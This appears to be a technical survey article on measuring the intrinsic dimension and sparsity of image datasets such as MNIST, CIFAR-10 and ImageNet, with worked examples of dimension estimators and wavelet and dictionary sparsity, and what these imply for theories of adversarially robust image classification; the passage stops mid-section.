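# Intrinsic dimension and sparsity of image datasets, and what they imply for robust learning

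## What theories of cheap robustness require of image data

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled examples. Someone who knows such a network can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network gives the wrong label. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023) describes a stop sign that a driving system classifies as a maximum-speed sign after such an alteration.

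Networks that resist these changes exist, but they tend to be larger than ordinary networks, need more training examples, and be less accurate on unaltered pictures. Several theories predict that these disadvantages shrink when the data have a hidden simplicity, for instance when pictures vary in only a few ways, or when a short list of numbers describes each one almost completely. Whether real images are simple in this sense has to be measured, and what to measure depends on the theory. Most of the measurements have been made on MNIST (handwritten digits in grey), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs of many kinds of object).

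### Attacks, and what resisting them costs

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, where d is the *ambient dimension*. It is 28 × 28 = 784 for an MNIST digit, 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, and 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 for an ImageNet photograph at the usual size. An attacker may change the list by at most a *perturbation radius* ε, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets every number change by up to eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. Changing every number by the full eight steps gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7, so a radius is hard to interpret unless its norm is stated.

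A toy digit classifier shows why many small changes add up. Suppose it multiplies each of the 784 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, by +1 or −1 and uses the sign of the sum as the label. With ε = 0.1, random changes of ±0.1 mostly cancel and move the sum by about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each change so that all of them move the sum toward the wrong label, for a total of 0.1 × 784 = 78.4. If a digit's sum is 40, the attack changes its label, but the random noise almost certainly doesn't.

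*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. Researchers estimate it by running strong attacks, and a better attack can only lower the estimate. The standard defence is *adversarial training*, in which each step searches for the worst allowed change to each training image and fits the network to the altered image. Formally, training minimises the average of max loss(x′) over the network's weights, where the maximum runs over all x′ within ε of the training image x. In *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022) report that the best CIFAR-10 network trained without extra data at that time had 60% robust accuracy for a radius of 8/255. Its ordinary accuracy was 85%, ten percentage points below that of the best undefended networks.

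### Why robustness can need more data

*Robust sample complexity* is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given robust accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) made it a subject of study. In the paper's Gaussian model, a label y is +1 or −1 with equal odds, and the image is y times a fixed pattern θ plus independent Gaussian noise at each of its d pixels. The pattern has a size of about 1 at each pixel, and the noise has standard deviation σ, a small constant times d^(1/4). In a large image, the noise at any one pixel is therefore much larger than the pattern, and a classifier can tell the classes apart only by combining all d pixels.

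Ordinary learning then takes only one labelled image. The classifier that uses this image as its weights errs on at most 1% of new images, with high probability. Robust learning at radius ε takes many more. For ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, averaging n labelled images reaches 1% robust error once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d images, no algorithm does appreciably better than a coin flip, so the growth with √d is exact up to a logarithmic factor.

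A rough calculation shows where the √d comes from. After averaging, each weight equals the pattern, of size about 1, plus noise of size σ/√n. The weighted sum for a new image is about d, one unit per pixel. The attacker can reduce it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is about ε·d·σ/√n as long as the noise dominates. The classifier still classifies the image correctly only if this reduction is less than d, so n must exceed ε²σ², where σ² grows as √d. The lower bound for all algorithms comes from a similar argument. Given only the n samples, new images of the two classes look like draws around two opposite centres. If every coordinate of those centres is smaller than ε, the attacker can shift both classes to the same centre, which makes them indistinguishable.

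The values of √d are 28 for MNIST, 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. The theorem does not specify its constants, so only the ratios between these values are meaningful. The model requires about fourteen times as many examples for images of ImageNet's size as for MNIST digits.

The Gaussian model spreads its noise over all d directions, so its data have about as little hidden simplicity as possible. Schmidt and colleagues also give a model in which robustness can be learned without extra examples. Every pixel is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers still need on the order of √d examples to become robust, but rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough to learn a robust classifier. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and a fixed rounding layer reduced the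 number of training images that a robust MNIST network needed. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network fitted its training images almost perfectly under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

Robust learning also does not generally require more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, study learning over all possible distributions at once. They measure the richness of a family of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. When some classifier in the family makes no robust errors, a number of examples proportional to the VC dimension divided by the target error suffices, whatever changes the attacker may make. This is the same rate as for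 ordinary learning. Their learner trains robust classifiers on random subsets of the data, including each example with probability one half, and combines the classifiers by vote. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) gives the same rate for this error-free case.

The two results are consistent. Linear classifiers on d pixels have a VC dimension of about d, so in the worst case ordinary learning already takes about d examples, more than the √d that robust learning takes in the Gaussian model. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution on which ordinary learning is exceptionally easy and showed that robust learning on it needs more examples. Hanneke and Shaeiri accordingly describe the need for extra examples as specific to a distribution, so whether it applies to images depends on the distribution of real images.

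### Low dimension and sparsity

A wire coiled into a spring occupies three-dimensional space, but one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any point on it. Its ambient dimension is 3, and its *intrinsic dimension* k, the number of variables needed to describe the data locally, is 1. The difference, here 2, is the *codimension*, which is the number of independent directions that lead off the wire. The *manifold hypothesis* is that real data likewise lie on or near a smooth surface of much lower dimension than the space around it. For digits, slanting or thickening the stroke would move an image along the surface, while changing pixels at random would move it off. Javanmard and Mehrabi quote estimates of k of about 14 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so if the estimate for MNIST is right, an attacker has 770 independent directions that lead off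 the surface.

*Sparsity* is a different kind of simplicity, in which a signal has few nonzero coefficients in some basis. Suppose a signal of 1,000 readings is the sum of three cosine waves of equal strength. Almost all the readings are nonzero, but only three of the 1,000 coefficients in a cosine basis are. One measure of sparsity is the *coefficient participation ratio*, which is the square of the sum of the absolute coefficients, divided by the number of coefficients times the sum of their squares. It is 3² / (1,000 × 3) = 0.003 for this signal and 1 for a signal with 1,000 equal coefficients. Near any one such three-wave signal, only the three strengths can vary, so the collection of these signals looks low-dimensional there. But other signals may use a different three waves, and there are about 166 million ways to choose three out of 1,000. A collection of sparse signals can therefore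 span the whole ambient space.

### Four conditions and their measurable counterparts

Each of the following is a condition under which some theorem holds. None is a finding about images.

The best-known condition is low intrinsic dimension. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in general, a network must be exponentially large in the input dimension d to classify robustly, even when a hyperplane separates the classes. The proof places points on a grid in the hyperplane and moves each one slightly above or below it according to its label. An ordinary classifier can recover the label from this shift, but an attacker can erase the shift. A robust classifier therefore has to store the label of every grid point, and the number of grid points is exponential in d.

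Suppose the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the classes are at least 2r apart in ℓ∞, and an attacker can change each pixel by at most cr for some c below 1. Then a network of size roughly (√d / ((1−c)r))^k̃ is large enough to resist the attack. Here k̃ is of order k log d, so the usual summary, "exponential in k", omits a factor of log d in the exponent. Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound that is exponential in k. Applying these results to real images would require measuring k, the distance between classes, and how sharply the surface bends. The upper bound also covers only altered images that stay on the surface, which is a serious restriction because an attacker who changes pixels freely will usually leave it.

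Javanmard and Mehrabi allow the attacker to leave the surface, but they assume a narrower model. An image is x = φ(Wz), where z is a hidden list of k Gaussian numbers, W is a matrix that maps them to d pixels, and φ is an increasing function applied to each pixel. For an attack of radius ε in the ℓp norm, the classifier that is most accurate on unperturbed images also becomes optimally robust as d grows, provided that ε·d^(1/2−1/p) becomes negligible relative to the smallest nonzero singular value of W. Knowing k is not enough to check this condition; one has to measure that singular value, which is how strongly the weakest hidden variable affects the pixels.

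In the worked example, every pixel has unit variance and all the singular values are equal, so each is √(d/k). An ℓ2 attack is then harmless if ε is much smaller than √(d/k), so more pixels help. For an ℓ∞ attack, d cancels from the same condition, and ε must be much smaller than 1/√k. Most robustness research uses these per-pixel attacks, and in this example a small k protects against them but a large codimension does not.

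The classical sparsity condition fixes a basis in advance. Its measurable counterpart is either the participation ratio of an image's coefficients or the share of the image's energy in its few largest coefficients. In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) let the learner choose the basis. Their encoder describes each image as a combination of a few patterns from a learned dictionary, and a linear classifier works on the coefficients. An attack can do harm by adding a new pattern to the description. The *encoder gap* is the margin by which all but s of the patterns stay out of the description, and the theorem requires this gap to be more than twice the ℓ2 radius on every training image. Sulam and colleagues computed the gap directly and found positive values on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but a positive gap can still be smaller than the theorem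 requires.

The loosest condition is on the volume a class occupies. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a classifier robust at ℓ2 radius ε can exist only if at least one class is *localized*, meaning that nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−εd). The paper's own term is "concentrated"; "localized" comes from later work. Images that are safe from attack must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to their class, and in high dimension almost all of a region's volume is close to its boundary. Reducing the radius of a 3,072-dimensional ball by 1% leaves about 4 parts in 100 trillion of its volume. Localization is a much weaker condition than low dimension, because any surface with dimension k below d has zero volume and data on it are therefore automatically localized.

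Concentration in a tiny set does not guarantee robustness either, since two classes could occupy the same set. Pal and colleagues get a guarantee by also requiring separation, meaning that each class has little probability within 2ε of the sets that hold the others. To measure the volume approximately, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, enclose each class in a box along its principal axes and divide the negative logarithm of the box's volume by d. When a class has fewer images than pixels, the box is flat and has zero volume, so they had to generate at least 30,000 altered copies per class to get a meaningful value. They regard the separation condition as generally intractable to check on real images.

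### Three meanings of "cheap"

These theorems concern different kinds of cheap robustness. The term can mean needing few training examples, needing only a small network, or losing little ordinary accuracy, and a result about one need not imply a result about another.

| Condition | What to measure on real images | What the theorem offers |
|---|---|---|
| Low intrinsic dimension | k, distance between classes, curvature | A smaller network, against attacks that stay on the surface |
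| Low-rank latent model | Smallest nonzero singular value of W against ε·d^(1/2−1/p) | No loss of ordinary accuracy in the limit |
| Sparsity | Energy in the largest coefficients; encoder gap against 2ε | Few examples beyond those for ordinary learning |
| Localized classes | Volume of the set that holds each class; separation of those sets | Existence of a robust classifier, at no stated cost |

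The loss of accuracy also depends on factors unrelated to dimension, such as how common each class is and where the classes lie. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for two Gaussian classes, one classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust if the classes are equally common, but not otherwise. With three classes along a line and the middle one slightly rarer than the others, the most robust classifier can be one that never predicts the middle class.

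Reducing the number of training examples is the hardest benefit to obtain. Robustness adds little to the bound of Sulam and colleagues, but the number of examples required still grows with d times the number of patterns in the dictionary, and sparsity does not reduce that product. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite a more favourable result for linear regression, where the lower bound on robust error is much smaller for sparse models than for dense ones.

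None of these theorems directly shows that data with low intrinsic dimension k needs only a small training set, but two of them can be combined to relate k to the number of examples. The VC dimension of a family of networks grows polynomially with the number of weights, so by Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound, the number of examples that the network of Li and colleagues needs is at most polynomial in its number of weights. That number of weights is exponential in k log d, where it might have been exponential in d. This is a large improvement, but the guarantee is still of little practical use. For MNIST, even if one takes the exponent to be k = 14 and ignores the logarithm, it allows for more than 10^20 weights.

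## The case that images are low-dimensional

The estimate of 14 for MNIST comes from distances between images. People who measure such distances usually expect a small k because they think relatively few causes, such as lighting, determine all the pixel values in a picture. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, used 698 pictures of an artificial face, each 64 × 64 pixels, as one of their test cases. Only the lighting and the vertical and horizontal orientation of the face changed between pictures, so three numbers determine all 4,096 pixel values, and the set of such pictures is a curved surface of dimension at most 3. A street photograph has many more causes, but on this view still far fewer than it has pixels.

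Levina and Bickel described a consensus in their field that methods work on data with thousands of coordinates only because the data are "not truly high-dimensional". Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat two supporting observations from a textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The first is that every image has close neighbours that are also images, such as copies with slightly different contrast or brightness. The second is that images are extremely rare in pixel space, since random pixel values almost never form a meaningful picture. However, rarity is weak evidence for a low dimension. Restricting each of MNIST's 784 pixels to the lower half of its range leaves only one part in 10^236 of the pixel space, but the remaining points still vary in 784 directions.

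Proponents also point to how few examples networks need to learn. Recording a function at every corner of a d-dimensional cube takes 2^d measurements, yet networks learn to recognise a class of images from a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Pope and colleagues cite theorems in which the number of examples needed to learn a boundary between two classes grows exponentially with k but does not depend on d. A small k would therefore help explain why networks can learn from so few examples.

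Spigler, Geiger and Wyart (2019) quantified this argument in *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods*. Kernel methods predict the label of a new image from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. With n training images, the error fell roughly as n^(−β), where β was about 0.4 for telling odd from even MNIST digits and about 0.1 for separating two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. If one assumes only that the correct answer changes at a bounded rate as the image changes, the best guarantee is β = 1/d for d-dimensional inputs. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so halving the error would take 2^784 times as many examples, compared with about six times as many at β = 0.4.

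A smoother target function allows a larger β. In the theory of Spigler and colleagues, β = 2s/d, where s is roughly the number of derivatives the target function has. If d is the number of pixel values, the observed exponents require s above 150 for both datasets, which they regard as unrealistic. With the dimensions they measured, 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, s falls to 3 and a little under 2, respectively. Low dimension alone doesn't explain the learning curves, because a dimension of 15 without extra smoothness would give a β of only 0.07 for MNIST. The formula also comes from an idealised case in which the target is a random Gaussian function and the examples lie on a regular grid. It makes a low k plausible, but the evidence for particular values of k comes from direct measurement.

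### From neighbour distances to a dimension

Nobody can list all the causes of a photograph, so the intrinsic dimension k has to be estimated from data. A neighbour-distance estimator infers k from how quickly the number of neighbours around a data point grows with distance. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) counts Levina and Bickel's maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) among the most influential of these methods.

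Suppose that n images are independent samples from a smooth density on a k-dimensional surface. For an image x, let T_j be the Euclidean distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour. Within a small radius R of x, we treat the surface as flat and the density as a constant f. A k-dimensional ball of radius t has volume V·t^k, where V is the volume of the unit ball, so the expected number of images within distance t of x is c·t^k, where c = n·f·V.

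Each of the n images has a small and independent chance of falling inside the ball, so the number of neighbours behaves almost like a Poisson process. As the radius t grows, new images enter the ball at random, at a rate equal to the derivative of the expected count:

λ(t) = c·k·t^(k−1).

Now suppose that N neighbours lie within R, at distances T_1 to T_N. The log-likelihood of a Poisson process is the sum of log λ over the observed points, minus the total expected count:

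L = N log c + N log k + (k−1) Σ log T_j − c·R^k.

The best values of c and k make both derivatives of L zero. For c this gives c·R^k = N, so the expected count equals the observed one. For k it gives N/k + Σ log T_j − c·R^k·log R = 0. Putting N in place of c·R^k and solving for k yields

k̂ = N / Σ log(R/T_j).

The unknown density has dropped out, which is the main attraction of the method. In practice it is easier to choose a number of neighbours m than a radius. Setting R = T_m makes the last term of the sum zero and leaves

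k̂ = (m−1) / Σ log(T_m/T_j), with j running from 1 to m−1.

Suppose an image's four nearest neighbours lie at distances 1.00, 1.05, 1.08 and 1.10. The logarithms of 1.10/1.00, 1.10/1.05 and 1.10/1.08 are 0.0953, 0.0465 and 0.0183, which add up to 0.160. The estimated intrinsic dimension is 3/0.160, or about 18.7. Distances of 1.0, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0 would give an estimate of about 2.8.

Nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension because most of a high-dimensional ball lies near its edge. Half the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius R lies more than R·2^(−1/k) from the centre. This distance is 0.5R on a line, 0.71R on a flat surface, and 0.97R in 20 dimensions. Neighbours placed at random in a 20-dimensional ball around x are therefore nearly all at about the same distance from x. The number of pixels is not in the formula for the estimate, so it can affect the estimate only through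 the distances.

A single image gives a very noisy estimate. Levina and Bickel calculate that, after a small correction for bias, its variance is k²/(m−3). With four neighbours the standard deviation is as large as k, so the 18.7 above means little on its own. With 20 neighbours it is still about a quarter of k. A usable figure requires an average over many images, and the result depends on the type of average.

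Levina and Bickel took the ordinary mean of the single-image estimates. David MacKay and Zoubin Ghahramani (2005) proposed averaging the inverses 1/k̂ and then inverting the result. If two images give 10 and 40, the ordinary mean is 25 and theirs is 16. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that when k is the same for every image, their estimate maximises the sum of the images' log-likelihoods. *Regularized Maximum Likelihood for Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (Gupta and Huang, 2012) mentions that it also removes a bias that is serious when m is small. Under the Poisson model, the expected value of k̂ is k(m−1)/(m−2), which is twice the true value for m = 3, while the expected value of 1/k̂ is exactly 1/k.

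*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, the other widely used method. It uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each image to its two nearest neighbours. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the k-dimensional ball of radius r₂ around the image. The ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds μ when the nearest neighbour lies within the smaller ball of radius r₂/μ, and the probability of this is the ratio of the two balls' volumes, μ^(−k). Half of all images should thus have a ratio above 2^(1/k), which is 1.41 for k = 2 and 1.035 for k = 20.

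To estimate k, Facco and colleagues compute the ratio for every image and let F(μ) be the share of images with a ratio of at most μ. A plot of −log(1−F(μ)) against log μ should be a straight line through the origin with slope k. They leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few outliers can spoil the fit. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) derives TwoNN and the MLE from the same local Poisson model, so both estimators share its assumptions. However, TwoNN needs the density to be constant only as far as the second neighbour. On 2,500 random points from a 14-dimensional cube whose opposite faces are joined, TwoNN gave an estimate of 14.09.

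Both methods overestimate the dimension of the artificial face pictures, with the MLE giving 4.3 and TwoNN giving 3.5 when the true value is 3. Levina and Bickel consider a value of about 4 reasonable because representing all the poses takes more than one basic picture of the face. They use the same argument for a video of a hand rotating along a one-dimensional path, for which the MLE gives 3.1. But the number of pictures one would have to add together is different from the intrinsic dimension. A surface with three coordinates is three-dimensional however much it bends. The errors are small compared with the 245,760 pixels in each video frame, but not compared with the true dimensions.

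### Estimates for the standard datasets

Pope and colleagues applied the MLE, with the average of inverses, to seven image datasets. SVHN contains photos of house numbers, CIFAR-100 has the same format as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes, CelebA contains celebrity faces, and MS-COCO contains everyday scenes. The columns give the estimate of k for four choices of m.

| Dataset | m = 3 | m = 5 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
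|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| SVHN | 9 | 14 | 18 | 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| CelebA | 9 | 17 | 24 | 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| MS-COCO | 22 | 33 | 37 | 36 |
| ImageNet | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

An ImageNet picture has 192 times as many pixel values as an MNIST digit, but ImageNet's estimated dimension is only three to four times MNIST's. The order of the datasets hardly depends on m. CelebA does move from below CIFAR-100 to above it as m increases, although Pope and colleagues write that the order does not depend on m at all. The number of classes seems to matter little, since CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimate than CIFAR-10 for every m.

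ImageNet has more than a million images, so comparing every image with every other would take over a trillion distance calculations. Pope and colleagues instead chose a random fraction of the images as *anchors*, searched the whole dataset for each anchor's nearest neighbours, and averaged over the anchors alone. Choosing anchors at random doesn't change the expected result. On generated pictures of tree frogs, they tried using one image in a thousand as an anchor, which reduces the work a thousandfold. Shrinking the whole dataset would also have saved work, but each image's nearest neighbours would have been further away, and the assumption of a flat surface with constant density is less accurate over larger distances.

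### A check on generated images

No one knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so Pope and colleagues tested the MLE on images whose dimension has a known upper limit. They generated these images with BigGAN, a network trained on ImageNet that turns 128 random numbers into an image of 128 × 128 pixels. They set 118 of the numbers to zero and let the other 10 vary. BigGAN consists of linear maps, shifts and a function that replaces negative values with zero. None of these operations can raise the dimension of a set, so the images form a set of dimension at most 10, although each has 49,152 pixel values.

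For pictures of basenji dogs, the MLE settled around 10 as the number of pictures grew, though it varied somewhat with m. TwoNN gave far too high a value for the same pictures, which was one reason Pope and colleagues preferred the MLE. For some other classes, including coffee, the estimates stayed below 10 for every m. Pope and colleagues suggest that the pictures of coffee do not use all ten dimensions. The test cannot confirm this, because 10 is only an upper limit on the true dimension, and the estimates may simply be too low.

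The test shows that tens of thousands of pixel values need not inflate the estimate, but the estimates were less accurate at other dimensions. With 10,000 basenji pictures and m = 20, the estimate was 11.8 for pictures with 8 free numbers, although their dimension can be at most 8. For pictures with 64 and 128 free numbers, the estimates were 31.9 and 31.3.

The generated pictures also help explain why the estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 roughly double between m = 3 and m = 20, even though averaging the inverses gives the same expected answer for every m under the Poisson model. Pope and colleagues attribute the increase to bias that grows with m, but much of it could simply come from correcting for the same bias twice. Levina and Bickel mention that dividing by m−2 instead of m−1 removes the bias of a single-image estimate. Doing this and also averaging the inverses gives (m−2)/(m−1) times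 the right value, a factor of 1/2 for m = 3, 3/4 for m = 5, 8/9 for m = 10 and 18/19 for m = 20.

Dividing the four MNIST estimates by these factors gives nearly constant values of 14.0, 14.7, 13.5 and 13.7. The CIFAR-10 estimates become 26 to 28. For Basenji pictures with two free numbers, the reported estimates rise from 1.1 to 2.2, but the adjusted ones all lie between 2.2 and 2.4. The formula that Pope and colleagues print divides by m−1 and would not have this fault, so the double correction is only a guess from the pattern of the numbers. If the guess is right, the low ends of their ranges are artefacts, and this method would put ImageNet's dimension at about 45 to 52 instead of 26 to 43, still far below the 150,528 values in each image.

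### Earlier and later values

Javanmard and Mehrabi credit their intrinsic dimension figures, about 14 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10, to Costa and Hero (2004), Rozza and colleagues (2012), and Spigler and colleagues. CIFAR-10 dates from 2009, after Costa and Hero's paper, so only the other two could have measured it.

Spigler and colleagues took random subsets of n images and plotted the average distance to the nearest neighbour, instead of using the MLE or TwoNN. If the data have dimension k, this distance should shrink as n^(−1/k). Ten times as many images bring the nearest neighbour 14% closer if k is 15, 6% closer if k is 35, and less than 0.1% closer if k is 3,072. The distances in MNIST shrank at the same rate as those between random points on a 15-dimensional sphere, and the distances in CIFAR-10 matched a 35-dimensional sphere. Comparing the images with simulated points was sensible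 because, in high dimensions, the power law holds only for very large n.

Estimates of MNIST's intrinsic dimension agree well. Facco and colleagues applied TwoNN to about a thousand handwritten 2s and obtained 13.4, within the range of 12 to 14 found earlier. They took this figure from subsets of 300 to 500 images, where the estimate stayed level as the subset grew, and attributed the higher estimate for the full set to noise. Pope and colleagues found 13 with 20 neighbours, and Spigler and colleagues found 15. These results are not fully independent. The methods use distances in different ways, but they all rely on Euclidean distances between lists of pixel values, so a distortion of those distances would affect every estimate.

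The dimension of CIFAR-10 is less settled. Spigler and colleagues' estimate of 35 is well above the 26 that Pope and colleagues report for 20 neighbours. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) applied TwoNN to the images of single CIFAR-10 classes and found a dimension of about 20, with 21 for cats and 23 for trucks. These figures can be compared with those for the whole dataset because dimension is a local quantity. Ten 20-dimensional surfaces side by side form a set that is still 20-dimensional near any one image.

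TwoNN has not always given such values. When Pope and colleagues ran it on all of CIFAR-10, it gave 11, compared with 15 for MNIST. They rejected TwoNN partly because it ranked MNIST above CIFAR-100, contrary to intuition and to the other estimators. They chose the MLE partly because its ranking was plausible, so that ranking, with digits at the bottom and ImageNet at the top, is weaker support for the MLE than it seems.

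For larger photographs, Salvatore and colleagues used LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms, at the usual ImageNet size of 224 × 224 pixels. They estimated its dimension at about 45 with TwoNN, close to the 43 that Pope and colleagues estimated for ImageNet with the MLE.

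## The case that images are sparse in wavelet and learned bases

An intrinsic dimension of 26 for CIFAR-10 describes the dataset as a surface on which images have the same few degrees of freedom everywhere. On a rival view, each image is sparse in a suitable basis, meaning that a few coefficients capture nearly all of it, though a truck and a frog need different coefficients. *Combating Adversarial Attacks Using Sparse Representations* (2018) argues that data must be sparse in some basis for learning to avoid the "curse of dimensionality", the exponential growth in the number of examples needed as the dimension d grows. That is an inference from the success of learning, which a low intrinsic dimension would also explain, so the coefficients themselves are better evidence of sparsity.

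### A wavelet transform of eight numbers

A wavelet transform describes the differences between neighbouring stretches of a signal at several scales. The simplest version, the Haar transform, takes the values in pairs and records the sum and the difference of each pair, both divided by √2. It then repeats this on the sums until only one is left.

The signal 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 is a dark stretch followed by a bright one. Of its four pairs, only the third, (1, 5), has a nonzero difference, which becomes 4/√2 = 2.83. The four sums, also divided by √2, are 1.41, 1.41, 4.24 and 7.07. Pairing these sums gives differences of 0 and 2 and sums of 2 and 8. Pairing 2 and 8 gives a difference of 4.24 and a sum of 7.07. The transform turns the eight values into eight coefficients, four of which are zero.

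Dividing by √2 preserves the energy, or sum of squares, which is 80 for both the signal and its coefficients. The four nonzero coefficients contribute 50, 18, 8 and 4, so the largest one retains 62.5% of the energy, the largest two 85%, and the largest three 95%. Running the steps backwards with zeros in place of the discarded coefficients gives an approximate signal whose squared error equals the discarded energy.

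Differences are zero wherever the signal is flat, so an edge affects only the one stretch at each scale that contains it. A signal of 1,024 values with a single edge therefore has at most 11 nonzero coefficients (ten differences and the final sum), wherever the edge is. The position of the edge determines which coefficients are nonzero.

For images, the transform compares the halves of square blocks. A 32 × 32 greyscale image with one straight vertical edge has at most 32 nonzero coefficients out of 1,024. One coefficient gives the image's overall brightness, and another compares its left and right halves. The other 30 come from the smaller blocks that the edge crosses, which number 2, 4, 8 and 16 at successively finer scales.

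The same count shows how fast the error falls. Halving the width of the blocks doubles the number of blocks that an edge crosses, but reduces the largest possible energy of each coefficient to a quarter. The total energy therefore halves from each scale to the next finer one, and keeping the s largest coefficients leaves a squared error roughly proportional to 1/s. This rate applies to flat regions separated by smooth edges. A picture full of grass or fur varies nearly everywhere and needs far more coefficients.

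### Learned dictionaries

The basis can also be learned from data. A *dictionary* is a collection of patterns, called atoms, and *sparse coding* approximates an image x by a combination of a few of them. The usual method chooses the coefficients z that minimise

½‖x − Dz‖₂² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of D are the atoms. The first term penalises the error of the approximation and the second penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients. A larger λ sets more coefficients to exactly zero. When Bruno Olshausen and David Field learned atoms from patches of natural photographs in 1996, most of the atoms became small oriented edges, much like wavelets. K-SVD, a widely used algorithm from 2006, alternates between encoding the training patches with the current atoms and refitting the atoms one at a time.

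Many dictionaries have more atoms than the image has values. For example, *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks* (2021) learns, without labels, a dictionary with far more atoms than a small colour patch has values, and most of a patch's coefficients are then small. With more atoms to choose from, fewer are needed, but some atoms resemble each other, and a slight change to the image can replace one with another. *Mutual coherence* measures this resemblance as the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, each scaled to length 1. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that the stability of sparse coding under noise depends on keeping this number small.

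Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) tested a single dictionary on ImageNet in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*. They applied a scattering transform, a fixed series of wavelet transforms and local averages that makes small shifts and deformations easier to handle. A learned linear map then reduced the output to 256 numbers at each of 14 × 14 positions, and a dictionary of 2,048 atoms encoded each position. They trained the dictionary to make the classification accurate. The table gives the share of images whose correct label is among the classifier's five best guesses.

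| What the classifier receives | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scattering coefficients | 65.3% |
| Sparse code | 81.0% |
| Approximation rebuilt from the sparse code | 79.3% |

AlexNet, the network that made deep learning popular for images, reaches 79.1%, and the much deeper ResNet-152 reaches 94.1%. About 4% of the 2,048 coefficients in the sparse code are nonzero. This is less sparse than it sounds, because those 82 coefficients encode only 256 numbers. The remaining error is still about half as long as the original vector. Energy is proportional to the square of length, so the loss is about a quarter of the energy, though Zarka and colleagues describe it as nearly half.

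Classification is 14 percentage points more accurate with the rebuilt approximation than with the scattering coefficients it approximates, so most of what the code discards doesn't help on this task. But the labels were used in training to determine what to discard, so the result doesn't show that small coefficients are uninformative in general. When Zarka and colleagues let a second matrix in the encoder vary freely, accuracy rose to 83.7%, but the output no longer solved the sparse coding problem.

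### A single number for sparsity

Counting nonzero coefficients works badly for photographs because hardly any coefficient is exactly zero. The coefficient participation ratio needs no cutoff. For the coefficients (3, 1, 0, 0), it is (3 + 1)² / (4 × (3² + 1²)) = 16/40 = 0.4. Multiplying by the number of coefficients gives 1.6, which one can read as an effective number of coefficients in use. Replacing the two zeros with 0.01 doubles the count of nonzero coefficients but leaves the ratio at 0.40.

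The ratio depends on the basis. The eight-value signal above has a ratio of 0.63 before the Haar transform and 0.41 after it. Gaussian noise has a ratio of about 2/π, or 0.64, in every orthonormal basis, so a value of 0.5 means only mild sparsity.

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) compared the ratio of an image's wavelet coefficients with the log probability that a trained density model assigns to the image. They used ImageNet test images reduced to 64 × 64 grey pixels. Sparser images were more probable, and the ratio captured what they call a "significant portion" of the variance in log probability. This suggests that wavelet sparsity is a real property of photographs. But the most probable images showed small objects on blank backgrounds and the least probable were full of dense texture, so no single s fits the whole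 dataset.

### Many subspaces instead of one surface

Suppose nevertheless that every CIFAR-10 image had exactly 5% of its 3,072 coefficients nonzero, which is about 154. All images that use the same 154 coefficients form a subspace of dimension 154. The set of all images this sparse is the union of about 10^264 such subspaces, one for each way of choosing 154 positions out of 3,072.

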